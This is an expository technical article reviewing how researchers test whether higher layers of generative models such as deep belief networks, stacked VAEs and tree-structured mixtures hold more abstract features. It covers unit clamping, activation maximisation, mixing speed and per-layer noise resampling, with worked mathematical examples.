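# Testing whether higher layers of a generative model are more abstract by sampling from them

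## Layered generative models and the claim that higher layers are more abstract

A generative model learns a probability distribution over some kind of data, such as photographs of faces, and can draw new examples from it. Many generative models produce their output through a series of hidden layers, and researchers have long expected the higher layers, those further from the data, to hold more abstract features. In an image model, the layer next to the pixels would represent edges and strokes, while the highest layer would represent something like whose face it is or which digit is written.

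Researchers can test the claim that higher layers are more abstract by resampling one layer while holding the others fixed, or doing the reverse, and looking at what changes in the output. If the claim is right, in a model of faces, resampling the top layer should produce a different face, while resampling the bottom layer should change details such as skin texture or a few stray hairs.

### Generating from the top down

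A generative model's training examples come from an unknown distribution, $p_{data}$. A neural network defines a second distribution, $p$, and training adjusts the network until $p$ is close to $p_{data}$ (Lai, Song and colleagues, *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, 2025). Most such models generate an output $x$ from hidden quantities called latent variables, written $z$. In a model of images, one hopes that these variables capture properties like an object's shape, colour or style. The model draws $z$ from a simple distribution called the prior, usually a standard Gaussian, and a network called the decoder turns $z$ into an image.

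A layered model has several groups of latent variables. Zhao, Song and Ermon (2017), in *Learning Hierarchical Features from Generative Models*, number them outward from the data, so that $z_1$ is the bottom layer, next to $x$, and $z_L$ is the top layer. The joint distribution then factors as

$$p(x, z_1, \dots, z_L) = p(x \mid z_1, \dots, z_L)\,\prod_{\ell=1}^{L-1} p(z_\ell \mid z_{\ell+1}, \dots, z_L)\; p(z_L).$$

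Read from right to left, the formula describes a way to generate an image, called ancestral sampling. We draw $z_L$ from its prior, then $z_{L-1}$ given $z_L$, and so on, with each layer conditioned on all those above it, until we draw the image. The formula assumes nothing, because it is only the chain rule of probability, which holds for any set of variables in any order. So calling one group of variables the "top" does not make it abstract. If the top layer does hold abstract features, that must be due to the networks and the training.

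Many models use a more restrictive version, the Markov factorisation, in which each layer depends only on the one directly above:

$$p(x, z_1, \dots, z_L) = p(x \mid z_1)\,\prod_{\ell=1}^{L-1} p(z_\ell \mid z_{\ell+1})\; p(z_L).$$

Here the top layer affects the image only through $z_1$. Once $z_1$ is fixed, the layers above it cannot change the image, so $z_1$ must already contain everything they contribute, whether abstract or trivial.

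### The model families

The oldest family starts from the restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM), which has one layer of visible units $v$ (the pixels) and one layer of hidden units $h$. Connections run between the two layers and never within a layer. Lee, Grosse and colleagues (2009), in *Convolutional Deep Belief Networks for Scalable Unsupervised Learning of Hierarchical Representations*, give its definition for units that are either on or off:

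$$P(v,h) = \frac{1}{Z}\,e^{-E(v,h)}, \qquad E(v,h) = -\sum_{i,j} v_i W_{ij} h_j - \sum_j b_j h_j - \sum_i c_i v_i .$$

$W$ holds the connection weights, $b$ and $c$ are biases, and $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Combinations with lower energy $E$ are more likely. An RBM has no top-down direction, so one generates from it by Gibbs sampling, which draws all the hidden units given the visible ones, then all the visible units given the hidden ones, and repeats until the distribution settles.

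A deep belief network is a stack of RBMs. Hinton, Osindero and Teh (2006), in *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*, trained the first RBM on images, froze its weights, and used the activity of its hidden units as the training data for the next RBM up. Their network for handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels had hidden layers of 500, 500 and 2,000 units, ten label units attached to the top, and about 1.7 million weights. Only the top two layers keep their two-way connections, and the connections below them run downward. The joint distribution is therefore $p(x \mid z_1)\,p(z_1 \mid z_2)\,p(z_2, z_3)$, and the network generates an image by Gibbs sampling between the top two layers and then making a single pass down to the pixels. Hinton and colleagues showed that training the higher layers in this way raises a lower bound on the log probability of the training data, but this result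 doesn't address what the new layer represents.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) adds a second network. Given an image, one would like to know which latent values probably lie behind it, that is, the posterior $p(z \mid x)$. Computing it exactly would take an integral over every possible $z$. The VAE instead trains an encoder, $q(z \mid x)$, to approximate the posterior, and it trains encoder and decoder together by maximising the evidence lower bound, or ELBO:

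$$\log p(x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}\big[\log p(x \mid z)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction of the image from its latent code. The second is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, and it penalises codes that depart from the prior. The gap between the two sides of the inequality equals the divergence between the encoder's estimate and the true posterior. In a stacked VAE, which has several latent layers, the penalty splits into one term per layer, each comparing the encoder's estimate for that layer with the prediction from the layer above. As with the deep belief network, no term in the objective rewards abstraction. Lai and colleagues describe how a decoder that can model the data well without $z$ may learn not to use it, and changing $z$ then has no effect on the samples.

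Generative adversarial networks (GANs) do without the likelihood altogether. A generator $G$ turns random noise into an image, a discriminator $D$ estimates the probability that an image is real, and the two train against each other:

$$\min_G \max_D \;\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{data}}\big[\log D(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log\big(1 - D(G(z))\big)\big].$$

*From Neural PCA to Deep Unsupervised Learning* (Valpola, 2014) distinguishes stochastic variables, which can add information of their own, from deterministic ones, which add none because the layer above fixes their values. The layers of a stacked VAE are stochastic, but the hidden layers of a basic GAN generator are deterministic because its only random input is at the top. These hidden layers contain no noise to resample, though a researcher can still overwrite their values by hand.

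Diffusion models generate by removing noise. A fixed process takes a training image $x_0$ and corrupts it step by step,

$$x_i = \sqrt{1-\beta_i^2}\; x_{i-1} + \beta_i\,\epsilon_i ,$$

where $\epsilon_i$ is fresh Gaussian noise and $\beta_i$ sets how much of it enters at step $i$. After enough steps practically nothing of the image remains. A network learns to undo the steps one at a time, and generation starts from pure noise and runs the learned steps down to a clean picture. Lai and colleagues treat this as a stacked VAE whose encoder is fixed in advance, with the noisiest image as the top layer, and the Markov factorisation carries over unchanged. Two oddities follow. In this standard form every latent layer is as large as the image itself, and the denoising network has hidden layers of its own, so "higher layer" can mean a noisier stage of generation or a deeper place in the network.

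### Where the hypothesis came from

The idea that higher layers are more abstract is older than any of these models. Valpola traces it to 1962, when the neuroscientists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported a hierarchy of increasingly abstract visual features in the cat's cortex. Engineers then set out to copy this hierarchy, and Kunihiko Fukushima's neocognitron of 1979 was an early attempt. Researchers later expected the same of stacked RBMs. *Deep learning systems as complex networks* (2018) gives the usual intuition, which is that each new layer learns from the hidden causes the previous layer found, so the representations become progressively more structured and abstract.

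*Representation Learning* (Bengio, Courville and Vincent, 2012) gives the argument people most often have in mind when they claim that higher layers are more abstract. First, depth allows features to be re-used, because the number of paths through a network can grow exponentially with its depth, and many higher features can draw on the same low-level one. Second, deep architectures "can potentially lead to" more abstract features at higher layers, because more abstract concepts can often be built from less abstract ones. Such concepts are generally invariant to most local changes of the input. The argument gives a reason to think that a deep network could represent abstract features efficiently, but whether training puts them in the top layers is an empirical question. The paper also notes that in some networks the designers build in part of the invariance by hand, through pooling, which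 merges the responses of neighbouring units.

The best-known evidence concerns image classifiers. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, trained an eight-layer network on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They took one strong activation at a time, set the rest of its layer to zero, and ran the network's operations in reverse to find the pattern of pixels that produced it. For each feature, they did this with the nine images that activated it most strongly. Layer 2 responded to corners and to conjunctions of edge and colour. Layer 3 responded to textures, such as mesh, and to printed text. Layer 4 responded to dog faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 to whole objects in varied poses, such as keyboards and dogs.

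Zeiler and Fergus also measured invariance directly, by shifting, scaling and rotating five images and recording how far the features moved. Small changes strongly affected the first layer but had less effect near the top, although the output was generally not invariant to rotation. The nine image patches that excited one layer 5 feature seemed to have little in common, but the reversed pictures showed that it was responding to the grass in the background. They stress that such pictures are not samples, since a classifier has no generative process to sample from.

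For a generative model, the early result that looks most like theirs is from Lee and colleagues, who built a deep belief network with pooling between its layers. They reported edges in the first layer, object parts in the second and whole objects in the third. They also scored how well single features told faces, motorbikes and cars apart. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the average score for faces rose from 0.39 in the first layer to 0.86 in the second and 0.95 in the third; for cars it rose from 0.43 to 0.72 to 0.87. These results support the claim that higher layers are more abstract, with two reservations. First, the upper layers in that test were each trained on a single category, so those trained only on faces were likely to learn face-like features. However, another network, trained on four categories mixed together without labels, showed the same trend. Second, pooling makes higher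 units cover a larger part of the image whatever they learn.

Zhao and colleagues judged in 2017 that generative models had shown feature hierarchies only to a limited extent, and none as rich as those in classifiers. Lai and colleagues still introduced stacked VAEs in 2025 as capturing features "at multiple levels of abstraction".

### Four things "more abstract" has meant

Part of the problem is that "abstract" covers several properties. For Bengio and colleagues, an abstract feature is mainly one that stays the same while many details of the image change. They also describe it as built from simpler features. Lee and colleagues emphasise that higher units need information from larger regions of the image, and their scores measure how closely a feature matches a category that people have named. In the standard account, in which layers progress from edges to parts to objects, all four properties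 increase together, so it is easy to treat evidence for one as evidence for the rest.

A single photograph can show that these properties need not occur together. Imagine a photograph of a woman's face, lit from the left, with a small scar through one eyebrow and some loose hair across the forehead. The direction of the light affects almost every pixel of the face, yet subtracting the brightness of the right half from that of the left gives a fair estimate of it, with no hierarchy of parts. The scar occupies only a few dozen pixels, but people have a word for it, and recognising scars in general would require building up from simpler features through many steps. The exact arrangement of the loose hair is made of hundreds of edges, but it is not invariant to much, since moving one strand changes it. A feature that is on whenever there is a horizontal edge anywhere in the picture is very invariant,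 because it would stay on through a change of person, expression or lighting, but it is only one step up from an edge detector and corresponds to no category that anyone cares about.

A sampling experiment tests some of these better than others. One can see or measure how much of the picture changed, but deciding whether the result is still "the same face" requires a viewer's judgement, or a classifier used in place of one. The samples show little about how a feature is built out of simpler ones.

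Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, use a newer definition from neuroscience, in which a concept is abstract when it points in the same direction in different contexts, regardless of detail or size. To measure this for squares and circles, one subtracts the network's average response to red circles from its average response to red squares, does the same for the blue shapes, and takes the cosine of the angle between the two differences. A cosine of 1 is perfect abstraction, and a probe trained to tell the red shapes apart will then tend to work on the blue ones too. In the simplified networks they could solve exactly, this kind of abstraction improves with depth. But they also proved that the nonlinear function at the end of a layer weakens it, so the score depends on whether one measures before or after that function. A layer could also score well while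 encoding only small local details, provided it encoded them consistently.

### Why a generator need not copy a classifier

Valpola points out that a label chosen from 1,000 classes carries less than 10 bits of information, while a colour photograph of 256 by 256 pixels carries several orders of magnitude more. Supervised training filters out whatever does not help a classifier predict the label, so its layers near the output are insensitive to much of the detail in the image. A generative model has to reproduce that detail. Valpola observes that the information that an image contains "a face" barely helps to reconstruct it without the face's position, size and orientation.

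Zhao and colleagues took the parts of a face and put them in the wrong places, leaving each part intact. No person would accept the result as a face, but Google's image classification service labelled it one with 93 per cent confidence. Detecting the parts is often enough to classify an image. A model that generated images from part detectors alone could produce a similar jumble, because nothing would ensure that the eyes matched in size and sat symmetrically about the centre of the face, a sensible distance apart. Zhao and colleagues therefore argue that most latent features in a generative model of images cannot be invariant to position and scale, the invariances classifiers are best known for.

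This does not rule out an abstract top layer. Bengio and colleagues distinguish invariant features, which discard information, from disentangled ones, which keep it but store each source of variation separately. A generator could disentangle features without discarding information. It could also divide the work between layers, as Valpola hoped hierarchical models would, with lower layers storing position, size and orientation so that higher ones could focus on "face". But training may not make the higher layers do this. Lai and colleagues describe stacked VAEs in which the lower layers and the decoder can already reconstruct the image, which leaves the higher layers with little to learn from. Zhao and colleagues prove that a perfectly trained stacked VAE would not need the layers above the bottom one.

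The classifier results therefore do not settle what the layers of a generator contain, so one has to examine those layers directly. This is easier with a generator, because one can find out what a deep layer represents by generating an image from it. Hinton and colleagues listed this among the attractions of their network in 2006.

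## Fixing one hidden unit and sampling downward

The earliest version of the test used a digit network built by Hinton, Osindero and Teh. The network had one label unit for each digit, and exactly one could be on at a time. To see what it had learned about the digit 4, they held the label unit for 4 on and generated images in the usual way. They drew ten images of each digit, running 1,000 rounds of Gibbs sampling in the top two layers before each new image.

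In a second experiment they began with an image of random black and white pixels, clamped a label, and looked at the output every 20 rounds. Each row of pictures shows the network moving from noise towards a digit. *Explanation of the digit movies*, a web page that accompanies the paper, describes runs from random starting states in which 300 rounds were not always enough for the network to settle on the right digit.

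If one label unit generates fours in many handwriting styles, it is abstract in the sense that it stays the same while details change. But Hinton and colleagues supplied the labels during training, so the network didn't have to learn the category without them. The samples therefore don't show whether its hidden units had learned anything similar on their own.

### Clamping a hidden unit

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, applied the same procedure to hidden units. For unit $i$ of hidden layer $j$, written $h_{ij}$, they first set aside every layer above $j$, leaving layers $j-1$ and $j$ as the top pair of a smaller deep belief network. They fixed $h_{ij}$ at 1 and ran Gibbs sampling between the two layers from a random start, resampling all units except $h_{ij}$. Every 100 rounds, they sampled downward from the current state of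 layer $j-1$ through the remaining layers to the pixels.

The resulting images come from a distribution $p_j(x \mid h_{ij}=1)$, where the subscript is a reminder that the model has only $j$ layers. One can print many of these images side by side, or summarise them by their average:

$$\mathbb{E}[x \mid h_{ij}=1] = \int x\; p_j(x \mid h_{ij}=1)\,dx .$$

Erhan and colleagues also wanted a method for networks that have no sampling procedure, such as the stacked denoising autoencoders they trained alongside the deep belief network. (A denoising autoencoder learns to restore inputs that someone has deliberately corrupted.) For these they introduced activation maximisation, which searches for the single image that excites the unit most:

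$$x^* = \arg\max_{\|x\|=\rho}\; a_{ij}(x).$$

Here $a_{ij}$ is the total input to the unit, and $\rho$ fixes the image's overall intensity, because otherwise increasing the contrast would often be enough to raise the activation. The search starts from random pixels and repeatedly moves the image in the direction that raises the activation, rescaling it after each step to the average intensity of the training images.

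The two methods sound quite different, but Bayes' rule connects them:

$$p(h_{ij}=1 \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid h_{ij}=1)\;p(h_{ij}=1)}{p(x)} .$$

Activation maximisation approximately looks for the $x$ that maximises the left side, because the probability that a unit is on rises with its total input. If the model draws practically the same image, $x^+$, whenever the unit is on, the average of the clamped samples is $x^+$. The right side is then zero everywhere except at $x^+$, so activation maximisation finds $x^+$ too. Erhan and colleagues add that the two methods should still give very similar results when the clamped distribution is merely much more concentrated than $p(x)$.

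The link between the average sample and activation maximisation weakens when the unit is on for several kinds of image. If a unit is on for both fours and nines, the average is a blend of the two that the model would hardly ever generate, while activation maximisation returns one sharp picture. The link should be especially weak for an abstract unit, which by definition stays on through many changes of detail. A crisp average is therefore, if anything, a sign that the unit is specific. A blurred average doesn't show that the unit is abstract, because a unit with no effect on the image would also produce one.

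### What the pictures showed

The networks had three hidden layers. One set learned from 2.5 million handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, made by elastically deforming the standard MNIST digits. The other learned from 100,000 patches of natural photographs, each 12 by 12 pixels. When a second-layer unit was clamped, nearly all the samples from the photograph network showed one pattern per unit. On digits, each unit seemed to have one or two clusters of images, or modes, so the average of the samples looked like a digit or like two digits on top of each other.

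Activation maximisation was surprisingly stable, with most runs for a given unit ending at roughly the same pattern from nine random starting images. Erhan and colleagues also tested each unit's pattern on the other units and found that it mostly activated the unit it came from. The third-layer patterns were complex, and some from the digit networks resembled digits. In the networks trained on photographs, the second layer of the deep belief network contained grating detectors, and the second and third layers of the autoencoder contained corner detectors.

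They concluded that higher units represent more complicated features, made by combining the features below. They based this on the pictures from activation maximisation, which cover all three layers. They published clamped samples only for the second layer, so the clamping experiment doesn't compare layers.

Both methods failed on photograph patches of 20 by 20 pixels. Activation maximisation no longer converged on one pattern, and the clamped samples had so many modes that their average was meaningless. Erhan and colleagues suspected that the methods had worked on digits and tiny patches because those images were simple, and doubted that any simple picture could represent a higher unit in a model of large images. The failure of the average is not very serious, since the individual samples can still be inspected, but someone then has to work out what dozens of varied images have in common.

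### Whole digits and parts of digits

On the digit data, the clamped averages almost always had the shape of a digit, whereas activation maximisation tended to produce something more like a piece of one. The reason is easiest to see by turning Bayes' rule around:

$$p(x \mid h_{ij}=1) \;\propto\; p(x)\; p(h_{ij}=1 \mid x).$$

A sample drawn with the unit clamped should both excite the unit and be plausible under the model's distribution $p(x)$. Activation maximisation leaves out $p(x)$, so it only looks for an image that excites the unit.

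Suppose a hidden unit detects a closed loop in the upper half of the image. The model draws a nine one time in ten and a bare loop, with nothing below it, one time in a million. The unit comes on with probability 0.9 for the nine and 0.99 for the bare loop. Activation maximisation therefore selects the bare loop, and the limit on intensity strengthens this effect because any ink used for the nine's tail leaves less for the loop. When we clamp the unit on and sample, the weights are $0.1 \times 0.9$ for the nine and $0.000001 \times 0.99$ for the bare loop, so nines turn up about 90,000 times as often, with the other units filling in the tail.

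Erhan and colleagues therefore suggest that the image parts may describe more accurately what the single unit does. This is clearly right for the loop detector, which someone who saw only the clamped samples could mistake for a detector of nines. Comparing the clamped samples with unclamped ones from the same model avoids this mistake. Tails are common in both, but loops are more common when the unit is on.

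However, a picture of a part may also be an artefact of the search. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) reviews work applying activation maximisation to large image classifiers. Without a preference for natural images, the search can produce unrecognisable high-frequency noise that the classifier confidently labels a bell pepper. Adding a preference for smooth images often gives several fragments of pepper scattered across the picture. This could mean that the network has learned only the shiny green skin and not the shape of a whole pepper, or that changing pixels one by one makes it easier to add another fragment than to assemble a whole pepper.

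Clamped samples help in judging abstraction because they show what can vary while the unit stays on, which a single optimal image cannot. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, brought this advantage to classifiers by putting $p(x)$ back. They described each step of the search as a sum of three moves: one towards a more typical image, one towards higher activation, and one in a random direction. Plain activation maximisation uses only the second. Using a trained image generator and a learned preference for typical codes, they sampled images that excite one unit in the fifth layer of a classifier, which earlier work had called a face detector. The samples included many kinds of human face, dog faces, and things that barely resembled faces, such as the windows of a house.

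That describes the unit much better than one optimal face would, and it shows both considerable invariance and a category that doesn't quite match the human one. It still can't show how often the unit responds to windows rather than faces, because Nguyen and colleagues chose the sizes of the three moves by hand to get good images. The unit also belongs to a classifier, and a separate network generates the images.

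### Chains that get stuck

Another weakness of clamping in a deep belief network is that Gibbs sampling may not produce representative images. It draws each state from the one before, and the resulting chain has to move freely among all the modes of the distribution, which is called mixing. A well-trained model puts nearly all its probability on realistic images and very little on anything in between. To get from a clear 3 to a clear 7 in small steps, the chain has to pass through very improbable images, so it may stay among the threes for a long time.

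The effect can be severe even with one hidden layer and simple data. *Emergence of Compositional Representations in Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (2016) reports that RBMs trained on MNIST mix poorly. Its experiments used parallel tempering, also called replica exchange, which ran ten copies of the chain at once on progressively flattened versions of the distribution. The flattened copies move easily between modes, and swapping states with them helps the original chain do the same.

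When a unit is clamped, a stuck chain can make that unit look more specific than it is. Twenty sevens in a row could mean that the unit stands for seven, or that the chain reached the sevens first and got stuck there. Erhan and colleagues acknowledge that their method is efficient only if the chain mixes well, which it doesn't always do. They found one or two modes per digit unit, but this may be partly due to slow mixing, because they took an image every 100 rounds, whereas Hinton and colleagues had waited 1,000. Restarting the chain from many random states would be a simple check.

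### Faster mixing in higher layers

Bengio, Mesnil and colleagues (2012), in *Better Mixing via Deep Representations*, used the speed of mixing to test the layers themselves. They proposed that chains mix faster when they run in higher layers, partly because those layers better disentangle the sources of variation.

Their example is a set of pictures in which some are photographic negatives of others. Moving from a picture to its negative in pixel space requires flipping nearly every pixel at once, and the images in between are improbable. If a high layer has one unit for "negative", the chain can get there by flipping only that unit. The same would hold for a unit that encodes an object's category separately from its pose and lighting.

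The experiments used a deep belief network and a stack of contractive autoencoders, each with two hidden layers, trained on MNIST and on the Toronto Face Database, whose images are 48 by 48 pixels. Contractive autoencoders learn codes that change little when the input changes slightly, and are sampled by alternately reconstructing the input and adding noise. On digits, a chain in the first layer stayed on practically the same image for 25 samples, while a chain in the second moved between digits. On faces, a second-layer chain moved from women to men through various expressions, while the first layer gave poor samples. In both kinds of model, second-layer chains also visited more classes of face in a fixed number of steps.

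Blending two faces gave a similar result. The code of a face was averaged with the code of its 200th most similar face, and the average was turned back into an image. Averaging raw pixels could produce a face with two overlapping mouths, but averaging in the second layer gave one mouth. When a face was blended with its nearest neighbour, the choice of layer made no visible difference.

They scored the samples by placing a small smooth bump of probability on each of 10,000 generated images and measuring how probable this made a set of real test images, so a higher score is better. Separately, they trained a linear classifier on the pixels together with the learned features. Bengio and colleagues reported:

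| Model, layer | Sample score, digits | Sample score, faces | Classifier error, digits | Classifier error, faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, first | 68 | 592 | 1.97% | 25.4% |
| Autoencoder, second | 121 | 2,110 | 1.73% | 24.8% |
| Deep belief network, first | −244 | 604 | 1.62% | 26.9% |
| Deep belief network, second | 138 | 1,909 | 1.33% | 26.5% |

The sample scores rise steeply from the first layer to the second. Faster mixing may explain part of the rise, because 10,000 samples from a stuck chain leave most of the test images uncovered, however good each sample is. The classifier was a check on whether classes had become easier to confuse now that chains could move between them. They had not, but on faces the gains were well within the error margins of around two percentage points. So the second layer of the deep belief network was far better to sample from, but it did not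 make the classes of face noticeably easier to separate.

The link from mixing to abstraction is weaker because Bengio and colleagues did not measure the degree of disentangling, which they left to future work. They defined better disentangling as some features carrying more information about one known factor and less about the others, and the face database came with known factors, including identity and emotion. Their results are consistent with the explanation they proposed, but also with others.

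An alternative explanation is that the higher layer fits its data more loosely. Bengio and colleagues point out that a poor model mixes easily, because it spreads probability between the modes, and that its samples look blurred. *Three Learning Stages and Accuracy-Efficiency Tradeoff of Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (2022) describes a general trade-off in RBMs between accuracy and ease of sampling, which is not just a product of bad training methods. The second layer's samples look better, which counts against this explanation, but ruling it out would require comparing layers that model their data equally well.

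Independence between features may matter more than abstraction for fast mixing. Roussel, Cocco and Monasson found in *Barriers and Dynamical Paths in Alternating Gibbs Sampling of Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (2021) that ordinary Gibbs sampling in an RBM is no more efficient than a standard method that works on the data directly. Making moves among the hidden units did help when those units encoded weakly dependent features. Such features can be local. In pictures of sixteen lamps that switch on and off independently, a layer with one unit per lamp would mix almost at once, even though each unit would represent only a single lamp.

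Later work has treated faster mixing mainly as a useful tool. Desjardins, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Deep Tempering*, let a lower layer swap states with the layer above it during training, so that the higher chain supplied the long jumps. They tested this on artificial data made from five images of random noise, with random changes to individual pixels. A single RBM with ten hidden units scored a log probability of −329.6 on test images, and the same RBM with a second one stacked on top scored −120.4. Because these images have no strokes or parts to combine, a higher layer can extract only which of the five images is present. That information is abstract in the sense that it survives changes of detail, but it does not amount to a progression from edges to objects. Fernandez-de-Cossio-Diaz, Roussel and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerated Sampling with Stacked Restricted Boltzmann Machines*,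 extended the approach to the Ising model of magnetism and to model proteins.

Faster mixing in higher layers also complicates comparing layers by clamping. The chain for a clamped second-layer unit runs between the first and second layers, while the chain for a third-layer unit runs between the second and third, where it probably mixes better. The third-layer unit could therefore produce more varied images even if the two units were equally invariant, and a reader would naturally mistake this variety for abstraction.

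### Sampling from a tree

A tree-shaped model avoids the problem because it needs no chain. *Tensorial Mixture Models* (Sharir, Cohen and colleagues, 2016) divides an image into 2 by 2 pixel patches and assigns a latent variable to each. Each variable in the next layer is the parent of a 2 by 2 block of variables below, and so on up to a single variable at the top. Every variable takes one of a fixed number of states. To draw an exact sample, one picks a state for a variable, draws each of its children given that state, and continues down to the pixels.

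Sharir and colleagues published samples from three layers of a model of MNIST digits. The third layer is a 4 by 4 grid of variables with 128 states each, the fourth is a 2 by 2 grid with 256 states each, and the fifth is a single variable with 512 states. The samples grow from small strokes in the third layer to complete digits in the fifth. Sharir and colleagues write that the samples "clearly demonstrate" the common belief that each layer holds more abstract features than the one before.

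The growth in size comes from the network's architecture, so an untrained network of the same shape would show it too. A third-layer variable controls one sixteenth of the image and a fourth-layer variable one quarter, so neither could draw a whole digit whatever it learned. The pooling in Lee and colleagues' network raised a similar doubt, but they also measured how well single features separated categories, and there is no such measurement here. Training does explain why the small samples look like strokes and the large ones like digits. But the labels contributed a lot to this, because the main term in the training objective rewarded correct classification, and the term for modelling the images had a weight of only 0.01.

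The pictures also can't be used to test for invariance, because each small image comes from a different state. A test would compare repeated samples from the same state to see what changes and what stays the same.

The structure of the tree gives a reason to expect rather little invariance at the top. Once the top state is fixed, the model samples the four quarters of the image independently. If a state meant "a 3, at any slant", the upper quarters could lean left while the lower ones leaned right, and the strokes would not meet in the middle. A state that produces coherent 3s must therefore also determine their slant and position, at least roughly. The top variable has 512 states, enough for about fifty versions of each of the ten digits, and a state that produces clean 3s is probably closer to a template for one version than to the general idea of a 3.

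## Redrawing one layer while the others stay fixed

A stacked VAE generates an image in a single pass from the top layer down, so there is no Markov chain that could get stuck. It adds fresh random noise at every layer. A researcher can generate an image, change the noise at only one layer, and see how the image changes.

This requires separating the noise at each layer from the influence of the layer above. Rezende, Mohamed and Wierstra (2014), in *Stochastic Backpropagation and Approximate Inference in Deep Generative Models*, did so by writing each layer as a prediction from the layer above plus independent Gaussian noise. In the version that Zhao and colleagues used,

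$$z_\ell = \mu_\ell(z_{\ell+1}) + \sigma_\ell(z_{\ell+1}) \cdot e_\ell .$$

The networks $\mu_\ell$ and $\sigma_\ell$ compute the mean and standard deviation of layer $\ell$ from the layer above, and $e_\ell$ is standard Gaussian noise. The top layer has nothing above it, so $z_L = e_L$. Rezende and colleagues point out that one can describe the same model either by the values of its layers, which depend on one another, or by the noises, which don't. They wanted this for training. It also makes the following test possible:

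1. Draw noise for every layer, and for the pixels too if the decoder's output is random.
2. Choose one layer, draw new noise for it, and keep all the other noise.
3. Recompute that layer and every layer below it, down to the image.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 to get a set of images that differ only in that layer's noise.
5. Make such a set for each of the other layers. Then start again from a new step 1, because the effect of a layer can depend on the noise elsewhere.

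Gulrajani, Kumar and colleagues (2016) ran an early version of this test in *PixelVAE*, using photographs of bedrooms. Their model had two latent layers and a random draw at the pixels, so they made three sets of images, one for each source of randomness, and compared them by eye. Room geometry seemed to vary with the top layer, and objects and colours with the layer below. Zhao and colleagues, and Cui, Wu and Han (2023) in *Learning Hierarchical Features with Joint Latent Space Energy-Based Prior*, later ran the test on other stacked VAEs. Both groups found that nearly all the variation came from the top layer.

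Comparing two models requires sampling both at the same temperature, preferably 1. Temperature multiplies the standard deviation of the noise at every layer. *NVAE* (2020), which introduced a VAE with dozens of groups of latent variables, describes the common practice of lowering the temperature when making sample pictures, which often improves the images but makes them less varied. In a linear model, a temperature of 0.7 would cut the variance from each redraw roughly in half.

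### Why to keep the noise and not the value

In a Markov model, the image can't change once $z_1$ is fixed, so redrawing a higher layer while keeping the values of the others has no effect on the image. In a three-layer model of digits, for example, this would be true of $z_3$ even if it had determined which digit to draw.

If we keep the noise instead, the new $z_3$ changes the mean and standard deviation of $z_2$, which changes $z_1$ and then the image. Each lower layer stays the same number of standard deviations from the mean predicted by the layer above. The two procedures are the same for the bottom layer, because redrawing it doesn't affect the layers above.

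*Discouraging posterior collapse in hierarchical Variational Autoencoders using context* (2023) shows more generally that a layer may carry information about the image that the layers above it lack, even if it makes no difference to the image once all the other layers are known. So if the image doesn't change when we change one layer and hold the others fixed, we can't conclude that the model ignores that layer.

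Keeping the other layers fixed makes more sense when every layer feeds directly into the decoder. Cui and colleagues built such a model, with a learned prior that ties the layers' codes together, and tested it by drawing a new code for one layer while keeping the others fixed. However, the new code has to be plausible alongside the old ones. If two Gaussian codes have a correlation of 0.9, fixing one removes 81 per cent of the variance of the other. A layer with a large influence on the image could therefore appear to have a small one, because its code can vary little once the others are fixed.

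Keeping the noise also has a weakness, because what counts as "the same noise" is partly a matter of convention. Suppose that in one digit model, positive noise at the bottom layer makes the strokes lean right, and that a second model is identical except that positive noise makes sevens lean left. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so both models generate the same distribution of images. But in the second model, if we redraw the top layer and a 3 becomes a 7, its slant reverses. The top layer would therefore appear to control slant in the second model but not in the first, even though the two models could not be told apart from any number of ordinary samples.

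### A linear example

A small model shows what the test can measure. Let each of three layers be a single number with variance 1, and let each lower layer equal 0.9 times the layer above plus noise:

$$z_3 = e_3, \qquad z_2 = 0.9\,z_3 + \sqrt{0.19}\;e_2, \qquad z_1 = 0.9\,z_2 + \sqrt{0.19}\;e_1 .$$

The factor $\sqrt{0.19}$ keeps the variance at 1, since $0.9^2 + 0.19 = 1$. Let the output $x$ be $z_1$ itself, which we can think of as the brightness of a plain grey picture. Substituting from the top down gives

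$$x = 0.81\,e_3 + 0.9\sqrt{0.19}\;e_2 + \sqrt{0.19}\;e_1 .$$

The three noises are independent, so their variances add. The top layer contributes $0.81^2 \approx 0.66$, the middle layer $0.81 \times 0.19 \approx 0.15$ and the bottom layer 0.19. If we redraw one layer many times and compute the variance of the outputs, we get that layer's share.

Someone looking at the pictures would see large changes from the top layer and small ones from the other two, and might conclude that the top layer sets the overall lighting while the lower layers refine it. But all three layers do the same thing, which is to make the picture lighter or darker. The top layer contributes more only because its noise reaches the output nearly undiminished. Changing the coefficient changes the shares:

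| Coefficient between layers | Top | Middle | Bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The top layer's share also depends on the number of layers. With ten layers and a coefficient of 0.9, it falls to 0.15, below the bottom layer's 0.19.

In a second model, the top layer sets brightness, the middle layer sets hue and the bottom layer sets grain, with variances of 0.66, 0.15 and 0.19. Each layer's share of the variance is the same as in the first model, but here each layer controls a different property. So the test can measure how much a layer contributes, but it can't show whether the layers contribute different kinds of variation. Showing that requires comparing the directions in which the layers move the output, and in the first model they all move it along the same direction.

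Measures of information have the same limitation. *Trading Information between Latents in Hierarchical Variational Autoencoders* (2023) divides the information that a VAE's codes hold about an image among the layers, and *NVAE* reports a similar quantity for each of 30 groups of latent variables, with about equal amounts in most groups. The amount for a layer needn't match how much the image visibly changes when that layer is redrawn. Recording the exact grain of a photograph takes a lot of information, but a viewer may hardly notice when the grain changes.

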